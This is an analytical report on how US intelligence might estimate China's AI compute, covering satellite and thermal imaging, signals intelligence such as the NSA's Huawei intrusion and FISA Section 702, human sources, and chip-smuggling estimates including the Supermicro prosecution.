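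### Sharper and more frequent pictures

Some of the best public evidence of what US spy satellites can see is a photograph of an Iranian launch pad after an accident, which President Trump tweeted in August 2019. To identify the satellite that took it, online researchers compared the apparent shape of the circular pad with the satellite's viewing angle and used shadows to tell the time, Boise State Public Radio (2019) reported. They identified it as USA 224, which experts widely believe to be a KH-11 reconnaissance satellite. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses such images, later declassified the original, according to OPB's *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (2022).

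Quartz's *What we can learn from the spy satellite image Trump tweeted* gives an estimate of about 10 cm per pixel for that image, at a time when the best commercial images had 30 cm pixels. An independent analyst quoted by WOSU Public Media (2019) put the tweeted image's resolution well below 20 cm. At 10 cm, nine pixels cover the area of one 30 cm commercial pixel. USA 224, the satellite thought to have taken the image, was launched in 2011, so the government may have better satellites by now.

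For data centres, the extra sharpness would mainly help analysts identify cooling equipment and count small fans. It might have prevented the mistake at Fairwater. But even a perfect photograph of a chiller doesn't show its operating point, which accounts for the possible factor-of-two error in Epoch's model. A sharper camera should therefore prevent some gross errors but improve a typical estimate only modestly.

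The government can also observe targets much more often than before. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites, began launching a large new constellation with a variety of sensors in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The agency had launched more than 200 satellites over several years, according to *Vigilance Without Delay* by its principal deputy director, Adkins (2026). The new constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day across all targets worldwide.

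The NRO's director, Chris Scolese, claimed in 2024 that "you can't hide because you're constantly being looked at" (Defense One (2024)). The agency has an interest in promoting its satellites, and they can image something without analysts recognising what it is. Adkins was more careful in August 2026, when he said that the agency's capability was "not infinite" and that it didn't have enough people to go through all the data (NRO (2026)).

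Frequent passes are also less useful for data centres than for mobile missiles. A typical data centre takes 18 to 30 months to build, so an image every few weeks is enough to follow most of the work. More passes do improve the chance of finding a gap in the clouds, or of seeing the site clearly before the roof goes on, when the foundations can show where rows of racks will stand. They can also show whether equipment is running. Epoch AI judged that one building at Horinger was operating, partly because moving fans had left coloured streaks in an image of 18 August 2026. Repeated images could show whether the fans keep running.

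### Heat, radar and vibration

A photograph of cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, and a thermal image can help show whether the site is running. Landsat-8, a public satellite, has thermal pixels 100 m across, which can blur a data hall together with its neighbours. SatVu, a British company, offers 3.5 m pixels, but its service has not been continuous. Its first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*, and WMO's *HOTSAT-2* dates the second satellite's launch to 30 March 2026.

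In December 2025, during that gap, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Texas and described it as near-real-time activity. The image showed the cooling systems and substations operating, but it was about two years old unless another sensor took it. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, heat often reveals a data centre's start-up days or weeks before the owner announces it. That is plausible, but SatVu has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the images.

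A government satellite with an equally sharp thermal sensor could have monitored Chinese sites throughout the gap. It isn't clear from the NRO's statements whether the United States has one. Adkins mentions work with companies on radar, optical devices and "novel collection phenomenologies" (new kinds of sensing), but doesn't describe any of them.

Heat can also help reveal concealed data centres. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared imaging particularly promising because an owner can hide a building's purpose more easily than its heat. But they also list ways to avoid detection, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues estimate that even a 200 MW cluster 35 m under the sea would usually warm the surface by less than its temperature naturally varies, provided there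 was a modest current.

Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. This makes them good for following construction, but radar images of a finished data centre don't show the chips inside.

Agencies can also measure vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions, a field known as measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT). For instance, ground vibration from compressors and fans might reveal an underground data centre that no camera could see. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that such methods are already used to detect underground construction.

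The sensors have to be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe MASINT as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, and add that operators could defeat it by damping the vibration. Teague and colleagues calculate that sensors in the sea could pick up the hum of an underwater cluster's transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 km away, but the signal can be ambiguous because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. Even so, this is probably the clearest case of an instrument that outsiders can't match, since a think tank can't plant a seismometer next to a Chinese industrial park.

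### What the roof still hides

Better sensors mostly improve the estimate of power. For the 100 MW building above, an exact power measurement would narrow the range from 34,000–167,000 H100e to 48,000–119,000. Learning that the building held Huawei's chips, without a better power estimate, would narrow the original range to 34,000–67,000. Knowing the chip model therefore helps at least as much as measuring power exactly, but no overhead sensor can identify the chips once the servers are indoors.

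The tenant is just as hard to identify from above. Epoch sometimes can't tell who uses a site even in the United States, where permits and company statements are much easier to get than in China.

An image also can't establish the workload. The bitcoin mine that SatVu imaged had the large cooling systems and busy substations of an AI data centre, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. Heat readings over several days might hint at the workload, because demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls while a training run is steadier. But bitcoin mining is steady too, and a chatbot company can fill quiet hours with other work. To learn which chips a site uses, who its tenant is or what it runs, an agency needs documents, communications or someone who has been inside.

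### Search effort or better instruments?

For large sites that nobody is hiding, most of the government's advantage probably comes from putting more effort into the search. Epoch's progress is some evidence for this, because it found much more compute while still relying on commercial images and public records. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated from earlier Epoch data that the sites Epoch had identified held 15% of the world's AI chips. By November 2026, Epoch put its coverage at 45%, though some of the increase may come from new sites opening or from a different way of counting.

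Searching a whole country is expensive for outsiders. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so imaging all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost at least $140 million, excluding analysis. Concentrating on China's ten national computing clusters would cost far less but could miss anyone with a reason to build elsewhere. The NRO doesn't pay per image for pictures from its own satellites, but each one takes satellite time that could have been used on another target.

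Software can reduce the work. Tearline's *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China with High-Resolution Panchromatic Imagery* describes a program that measures how much of each image buildings cover, so that analysts can find regions where industry is growing quickly. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab has led work on a global dataset of heavy construction to help develop automated searches. Neither project is specifically about data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centres still mainly conceptual. Clymer's result suggests that it could work for the larger ones, at least as a first filter. Outsiders can write such software too, but an agency has many more images to run it on.

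Better instruments matter more once an agency has identified a particular building to examine. A thermal image could show that a supposedly empty hall is running, and a nearby sensor could help confirm that a mine contains machinery. An agency that used only commercial images, but could buy and study as many as it wanted, could probably find nearly all the large, open sites that it finds with its own satellites. It would do worse against deliberate concealment. For sites below about 10 MW, even the government's best camera is unlikely to help much until the agency knows where to look.

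## What can intercepted communications, network intrusions and human sources add?

People have to write down much of what satellites can't see inside a data center. They order chips, sign leases and reserve machines for training runs, and most of these steps produce a document or a message. An intelligence agency can intercept the message, break into the computer that stores the document, or recruit someone who has read it.

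With the right records, an agency could work on all five unknowns about Chinese compute:

| Unknown | Records that would help | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchase orders, delivery lists, inventories | Chip makers, server companies, each owner |
| Location of sites | Building and electricity contracts | Developers, grid companies |
| Owners and users | Leases, invoices | Landlords, tenants, their banks |
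| Workloads | Job schedules, which assign machines to tasks | Engineers and their managers |
| Capacity rented abroad | Cloud contracts, usage bills | Providers and their Chinese customers |

Records can also reveal plans. Satellite images give early warning of a new building, but not of an order for 50,000 chips for an existing hall. An agency could learn from a training schedule when a lab plans to start its next large run and how many chips it has set aside.

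Some of these questions can be answered with far fewer records than others. A single lease can show who uses a campus, while calculating a national total requires the records of every large seller or every large owner, plus some way to count unrecorded chips.

### The Huawei operation

The best-documented US intrusion into a Chinese technology company is the one into Huawei by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. The New York Times and the German news magazine Der Spiegel reported on it in March 2014, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) reported that the agency had created back doors into Huawei's networks. *Targeting Huawei* (Der Spiegel, 2014) added that the NSA had also targeted China's former president Hu Jintao, the Trade Ministry, banks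 and telecommunications companies.

ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* says the operation, code-named Shotgiant, started in 2009. By 2010 the NSA's hacking unit had got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, IEEE Spectrum reported. It could read employees' email, including that of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and it copied the source code of some products. It also obtained information on 1,400 customers.

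The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei was spying for the Chinese government. It also wanted to exploit the company's equipment because "many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products," according to one of the documents, quoted by Sanger and Perlroth. Nothing in the published material suggests that anyone was trying to count what Huawei made.

An NSA spokeswoman wouldn't confirm the operation, saying that the agency doesn't comment on specific alleged activities. She also said that it doesn't steal trade secrets to help American companies. The evidence is still strong because the documents came from inside the agency, although the two publications printed only part of what they had seen.

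In 2010 Huawei mainly sold telecommunications equipment. It is now the leading source of compute in China by rated speed, so today's equivalent of that customer file would be a list of who has bought its Ascend chips and how many each buyer received. Such a list would be more useful than photographs of Horinger, where outsiders have had to infer which chips are installed. It would also name the buyers whose sites nobody has found.

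But all of this is more than twelve years old. Huawei has known about the intrusion since at least March 2014 and has had good reason to look for others. The documents show that the NSA was once able to gain deep access to the company and thought it worth the effort. The NSA has probably kept trying, since Huawei matters much more to US policy now than it did in 2010, but there is no public evidence of whether it has succeeded.

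Intelligence agencies can also collect data without analyzing it. The NSA took so much from Huawei that its analysts didn't "know what to do with it", according to press reports relayed by Common Dreams (2014). An agency could have Huawei's sales records for its Ascend chips and still have no estimate of Chinese compute if nobody had asked an analyst to add them up.

### Accusations from China

Chinese authorities have accused the United States of several more recent intrusions. They are an interested party, and they have often made these accusations while Washington was accusing China of hacking.

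- In 2022 they accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research.
- In December 2024 China's national computer emergency team said that a suspected US intelligence agency had attacked two technology companies to steal trade secrets. CyberScoop reported that one target was a design and research unit for advanced materials, and that the attackers allegedly got in through a flaw in a document management system.
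- In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games. The alleged targets included Huawei, according to Chen, Master and Lee, in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.
- In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which maintains the country's standard time. It said the NSA had stolen information from employees' phones in 2022 through flaws in the messaging service of a foreign brand, and had used 42 types of cyberweapon against the centre's internal networks, Fortune (2025) reported.

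In February 2024, researchers at the security company SentinelOne reviewed earlier Chinese accusations and found that they lacked the technical analysis needed to verify them. Until 2023, the researchers wrote, the Chinese reports recycled old leaked US intelligence documents. Such reports add little to the leaks. From mid-2023, the Chinese authorities stopped attempting technical proof and just published the allegations in state media. The review predates the last three accusations in the list, so it is a reason to treat them with caution but can't show that they are false.

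The Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman also complained in August 2026 that the United States had never responded to the accusation about the time centre, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. But the NSA wouldn't discuss the Huawei operation either, even after its own documents had appeared in the press, so it would probably stay silent whether the new accusations were true or false.

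Even if all of these accusations are true, they are weak evidence about compute, because China doesn't mention chip inventories or AI data centres in any of them. The 2024 case is the most relevant, because someone who can copy design files from a technology company's document system could probably copy its purchase orders too. The accusations would mainly show that US agencies could still get into well-defended Chinese networks a decade after the Snowden leaks. They also cover only operations that China thinks it has detected, so they leave out the intrusions most useful to an agency today, which are those China hasn't found.

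### What American companies must hand over

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel US communications and cloud companies to hand over foreigners' communications, without a separate court order for each person. Intelligence agencies can therefore obtain messages that pass through these companies without breaking into a network.

Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure for Section 702 surveillance. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to a special court, describing how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The court can approve the certification for up to a year. Agencies then pick the targets, who must be non-US persons reasonably believed to be abroad, and the government directs companies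 to help. A company can challenge a directive before the court, but the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that agencies select a target by a phone number or email address. They can require an email company to hand over a particular address's messages, and can compel access to the internet's "backbone", the main lines that carry traffic between networks. According to Grayer's *FISA* (2026), the government's privacy oversight board has mentioned another "highly sensitive technique", authorised in 2022, but didn't describe it.

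The official estimate for 2025 is 349,823 targets. Nobody has published how many of them are connected to Chinese AI, but the number of people worth following for this purpose is fairly small. If there were 3,000 such purchasing managers, data centre landlords and chip brokers, they would make up less than 1% of the total.

A bigger limitation is that employees of Chinese companies mostly write to each other on Chinese services, which Section 702 doesn't cover. Their foreign counterparts are more likely to use American services. A landlord in Malaysia or a reseller in Singapore, for example, may well arrange a deal through an American email account. Section 702 is therefore probably most useful for tracking rented capacity and smuggling, the two channels for which public estimates have the widest ranges, and least useful for tracking chips that one Chinese company sells to another.

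Careful smugglers can use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. The company carrying the messages therefore can't hand over their content, but it may still have account details and connection records. These records can show that a shell company's director was in touch with a server dealer shortly before a shipment, but not how many chips were in it.

Section 702 may also let the government see some of what Chinese companies rent from American clouds. ChinaTalk argued that the government would need a new law or a Commerce Department rule to get this information from providers. That looks right for a complete list of Chinese customers, because an agency using Section 702 must already have a specific target in mind. But the claim is probably too strong for a customer the agency has already identified. Apple says a court order under the Act can require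 disclosure of stored cloud content, subscriber information and connection records, and a company that rents out AI chips has similar data about its customers. However, a Chinese lab that rents through an intermediary might appear only under the intermediary's name. The court's latest approval, from March 2026, is also unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it covers commercial AI compute.

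Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress hadn't agreed on a renewal, but directives already issued stay in force until they run out. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reported that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies wouldn't start refusing to comply. Some supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December.

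If Section 702 expires in March, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A Chinese ministry would easily meet that standard, but a private reseller in Singapore often wouldn't, so collection on smuggled and rented chips would suffer most. Intrusions like the one in Shenzhen would be unaffected, because Section 702 governs surveillance conducted inside the United States.

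### Recruiting people in China

China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Reuters' *China killed CIA sources, hobbled US spying from 2010-2012* (2017). It was one of the worst known losses for the agency, which runs most US human intelligence abroad, and the network had taken years to build. The figures are unofficial, as the Times relied on ten current and former officials who spoke anonymously.

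Investigators disagreed about what caused the losses. Some suspected a traitor inside the CIA, others thought China had hacked the system the agency used to communicate with its sources, and a third group blamed careless spy work, according to DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017). Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* reported the arrest of Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former officer at the centre of the hunt for a traitor. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass defence information to China. His plea doesn't settle whether he alone caused the losses, since China could have both had a source and hacked the system.

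The NSA was reading the Huawei founder's email in the same years that the CIA's network of agents in China was collapsing. One kind of collection can work very well in a country where another barely works, so the loss of these agents is weak evidence of what US intelligence as a whole knew about China, even at the time.

William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network of sources in China, and in 2025 it published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to get in touch. Neither reveals much about how well recruitment is going. A director has good reason to sound confident either way, and the videos show only that the agency wants more sources. They were also aimed at officials, who would know more about policy and state projects than about how many chips a private cloud company has installed.

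China has made it harder to recruit human sources. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets to any documents or data related to national security and interests. The wording is vague enough that it could cover someone who gives a foreigner a data centre's equipment list. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Meeting a source abroad is much safer than in Beijing, so cancelled trips remove opportunities. But limits on prominent researchers don't stop an equipment salesman from flying to Singapore, and he may know more than they do about chip deliveries.

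The best argument that human intelligence could still work is the number of people who know something. Chip purchases involve buyers, sellers, hauliers, installers and accountants. Investors hear about hardware too, as the leaked transcript of a DeepSeek investor meeting shows. If *n* people know a fact, and each has a small independent chance *p* of revealing it to an agency in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

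P(at least one source) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a one in a thousand chance each year of learning a secret from any given person who knows it. The agency then has about a 2% chance of learning a secret that 20 people share, and about a 63% chance if 1,000 people share it. This calculation treats the chances as independent, which they aren't really, because a crackdown frightens everyone at once and a single traitor can expose many sources. Still, it suggests that an agency is much more likely to learn what hardware is in a large campus than what a small planning group intends to do with it.

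Most of these people have only narrow knowledge. A technician may know the chips in one hall, and a purchasing manager the orders of one company for one year. They can also be wrong or dishonest. A paid source has a reason to exaggerate, and Chinese counter-intelligence officers can feed false figures through someone they control. Stolen documents can be false too, since a manager who bought smuggled chips may have recorded them as something else. An agency would trust a delivery list more if it was consistent with both the account of a source at the site and the building's power supply.

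### Whether old routes are still open

China has had more than a decade to respond to the Snowden leaks. Companies that replace American network equipment with Chinese products remove any access an agency had through the American equipment. But the NSA studied Huawei's products because it wanted to get into networks that used them. If it has kept up that work, a company that switches to Huawei equipment could be as exposed as before. Outsiders can't tell whether switching makes a company safer, since Huawei has probably rewritten much of the code that the NSA copied.

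Encryption hinders interception much more than intrusion. An agency that copies an encrypted message from a cable may be unable to read it, but one that has broken into the sender's phone can read the message before the phone encrypts it. China alleges roughly this method in the case of the time centre's employees. Wider encryption therefore pushes an agency towards hacking particular people and machines, which takes more effort per target and risks discovery. Hacking would be a reasonable way to learn the plans of three or four leading labs, but using it to survey hundreds of data centre owners would take far more work.

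AI may make network intrusion easier. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could make it faster to find and exploit software flaws, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He didn't allege that anyone had used them against China. Defenders can use the same kind of tool to find and repair flaws first, so it is too early to say which side will gain more.

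### From one company to the whole country

Suppose an agency had perfect figures for one of the four channels in ChinaTalk's count, and those figures matched its central estimate. If the agency knew no more than ChinaTalk about the other three, adding up the ranges would give:

| Channel known exactly | Range for the total (H100e) | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8–4.8 million | |
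| Chinese-made chips | 2.1–4.6 million | 18% |
| Smuggled chips | 2.0–3.9 million | 38% |
| Remote access | 2.2–4.0 million | 39% |

Huawei is only one of China's chip makers, so even a complete repeat of Shotgiant would narrow the range for the total by less than the 18% for Chinese-made chips. That would be a major intelligence success, but it would still leave a gap of more than 2.5 million H100e. The Huawei operation therefore doesn't show that US intelligence knows the size of China's fleet.

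Access to a few companies could reveal more about rented capacity. Most of the capacity listed at foreign sites with likely Chinese tenants is in the three Johor data centres, and ByteDance is probably the main customer of the company that operates the two largest. An agency that could read ByteDance's and that operator's records might therefore learn a large part of the total. It would miss any smaller amounts that Chinese companies rent from ordinary cloud services, which the list of sites doesn't cover.

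Smuggling has no such centre. An agency will learn about some deals from intercepted messages and others from informants, and must estimate how many it has missed. One way is to compare the two lists, as biologists do when they estimate a fish population by tagging some of the fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

Estimated total = deals on list A × deals on list B ÷ deals on both lists

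If intercepts revealed 40 deals and informants reported 30, with 12 on both lists, the informants would have reported 30% of the intercepted deals. If they reported the same share of all deals, the total would be about 100. The agency would have seen 58 of them and could estimate that it had missed about 42. Public researchers can try the same method with court cases and news reports, but these often describe the same investigations.

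The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a deal more likely to appear on the other. Careless smugglers tend to be both easy to intercept and easy to inform on, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If carelessness explained 6 of the 12 shared deals, using only the other 6 as the overlap would raise the estimate from 100 deals to 200. An agency would also have to estimate how many chips the deals involved, and one sale on the scale of the alleged Supermicro plot could involve more chips than dozens of small ones.

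## How well can the US government follow the chips themselves?

Most AI chips smuggled into China are Nvidia's, and very likely so are most of those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Because Nvidia is American, and American companies often built the servers containing the chips or still own them, the US government can legally demand many of the records about these chips instead of obtaining them through espionage. How much this helps depends on where in the supply chain American companies stop holding the records, and on whether the records are accurate.

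### From the factory to the rack

Nvidia and AMD send their chip designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies), which produces almost all of the world's advanced processors. TSMC also dominates the packaging step, which joins the processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. A company such as Dell or Supermicro then builds the finished chips into servers, which may pass through distributors, freight companies and several customs offices before an operator installs them in racks.

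| Step | Who has the records | What they can reveal | Can Washington compel them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first sale | Nvidia, AMD | Chips sold to each direct customer | Yes |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Output for each customer | Not easily, but TSMC has reason to cooperate |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro, Asian manufacturers | Serial numbers, declared end user | Yes, from American companies |
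| Resale and shipping | Distributors, freight companies | Next buyer, delivery address | Rarely, outside the United States |
| Customs | Each country on the route | Type of goods, value, declared destination | Only its own |
| Operation | Cloud companies, data centre owners | Tenants, hours used | From American companies, case by case |

The US government can subpoena an American company or make reporting a condition of an export licence. It has much less power over a freight company in Kuala Lumpur. It can threaten to cut off a foreign company's access to American technology, but otherwise it has to ask for cooperation. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there, Fortune (2025) reported. The US government presumably asked because it couldn't follow the shipments well enough itself, though it may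 also have wanted Malaysia to stop some of them.

American records help much less with Huawei's chips, because Huawei's sales within China never pass through an American company. Records of memory sales are a partial exception. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. If Huawei depends on foreign memory that much, the government could use three memory makers' sales records to estimate an upper limit on its output. That limit would be loose if Huawei had stockpiled memory or bought it through intermediaries.

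### Chips with a known owner

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the figures are almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e), because ChinaTalk gives Epoch's world total as 20 million H100e.

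The last group may be smaller. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100e. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the corrected figure for the last group would be about 2.4 million.

The 1.12 million figure for China also seems to leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch added to its ownership data only at the end of that month. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 gives 1.78 million, close to the other central estimates for chips physically in China. Nvidia had sold the smuggled chips, so before that update they must have been counted as belonging to owners outside China.

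This is also the main weakness of the records that Washington can compel companies to hand over. Nvidia's sales ledger would give the government exact figures for first sales, which is better than anything Epoch has. But smugglers get chips by deceiving the seller, so their front companies appear in the ledger as ordinary customers in Singapore or Malaysia.

### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first, which it calls diversion, starts from cases in 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had left legitimate supply chains. Those cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (about 141,000) and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (about 111,000), account for 89% of that total.

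The Megaspeed figure is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China or in a warehouse, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China, which is suggestive but doesn't show where the chips are.

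Epoch then had to guess what share of all diversion these cases represent. It used a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). The total depends heavily on this guess. If every alleged chip had reached China, it would be about 350,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, 1.1 million at 25%, and 2.8 million at 10%. Epoch also allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and its median estimate was 530,000.

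The government should do better with the first input than with the second. It knows about investigations that it hasn't announced, so its list of cases is longer than Epoch's. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from detected cases alone, so even an official with access to every Justice Department file would have to guess how much smuggling went undetected.

Epoch's other method estimates black-market sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled up the result to include deals that bypass the market, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

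This approach follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but the researchers called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch reached 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, by averaging random draws from its two results and giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Epoch acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the range. This assumes the errors in the two methods partly cancel, which they may not. If Epoch had instead picked one method at random for each draw, the lower end would have been between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. That wider range seems a fairer description of what outsiders know.

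ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 and Epoch's estimate both build on the think tank's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Epoch's count of smuggled chips is only 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100e figure is 47% higher because it assumes that a larger share were Nvidia's newer and faster B200s.

The black market may be where an intelligence agency could most easily improve on public knowledge. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers advertise. New York Times reporters contacted and spoke to 11 sellers, and Wall Street Journal reporters 25. An agency could have people pose as buyers and ask far more sellers about stock, prices and delivery times, several times a year. Sellers exaggerate, but an agency that bought a few servers could record their serial numbers and ask Nvidia who the original customers were.

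### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips.

The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100e if the mix of chips and their prices were the same as Epoch assumes for the Supermicro case. Adding that to the 141,000 H100e from Supermicro could count some servers twice.

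Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods originally came from, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a server that travelled from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong could appear in one set of figures and not the other. Customs codes alone also can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware points out. Still, $3.2 billion is more than five times what Malaysia recorded, and the route matches what prosecutors and journalists have described.

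Shipment-level data show much less. C4ADS searched trade records for explicit mentions of restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, or about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in six months. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

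The gap also suggests that some importers declare smuggled servers to Chinese customs. They have little reason not to, since they are hiding from American investigators. If so, the detailed declarations behind China's totals may list importers, quantities and perhaps models for a large part of the smuggled compute, although outsiders see only the totals. An agency that can break into Chinese government networks could find those files more useful than hundreds of intercepted messages between smugglers. Their existence would also weaken the argument that nobody in China has a count of smuggled chips.

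### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from a manufacturer that the indictment doesn't name but that is widely believed to be Supermicro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that two people at the manufacturer, including a co-founder, and an outside broker had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer allegedly shipped them to Taiwan and on to the buyer, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

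The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro points out that it isn't a defendant. Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but doesn't settle how much of the $2.5 billion ended up in China. Epoch assumes that at least half did.

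The charges, which became public in March 2026, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Zakaria had used reported cases to help set his simulation's lower bound, so he raised that bound to reflect the new allegations. The median rose by 72,000, only about half of what Epoch attributes to the Supermicro case, presumably because the first version already allowed for some unreported smuggling.

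The number of smuggled chips in China hadn't changed, but Zakaria had learned something that investigators already knew. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment, according to Epoch AI, and a Commerce officer inspected its warehouse. In the months before the indictment, anyone in government with access to the file could have made a better estimate than ChinaTalk's. This is probably the clearest documented example of the government knowing something important about Chinese compute that the public didn't.

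The case is less impressive as an example of following chips. AsiaOne dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. Prosecutors can now say in which weeks $510 million worth of servers left for China. If officials had known that at the time, they would probably have stopped at least some of the shipments, unless they were letting the scheme run to gather evidence. It seems more likely that investigators reconstructed the route afterwards from messages, invoices and camera footage.

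Other cases have similar delays. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice also charged three people with sending servers to China through Thai companies, in a conspiracy that it says began around May 2023. The government may have known about the scheme for much of those nearly three years, since building a case takes time. Because of such delays, indictments in late 2026 mostly cover smuggling from 2024 and 2025, and outsiders can't tell which current schemes the government has found.

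Indictments are also an unrepresentative sample of smuggling cases. Prosecutors prefer cases with a defendant they can arrest and evidence they can show in court. All four people charged in a Florida case over Nvidia chips lived in the United States, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. A scheme run entirely by foreigners in Asia could be much larger and still never reach an American court.

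### Trackers in the boxes

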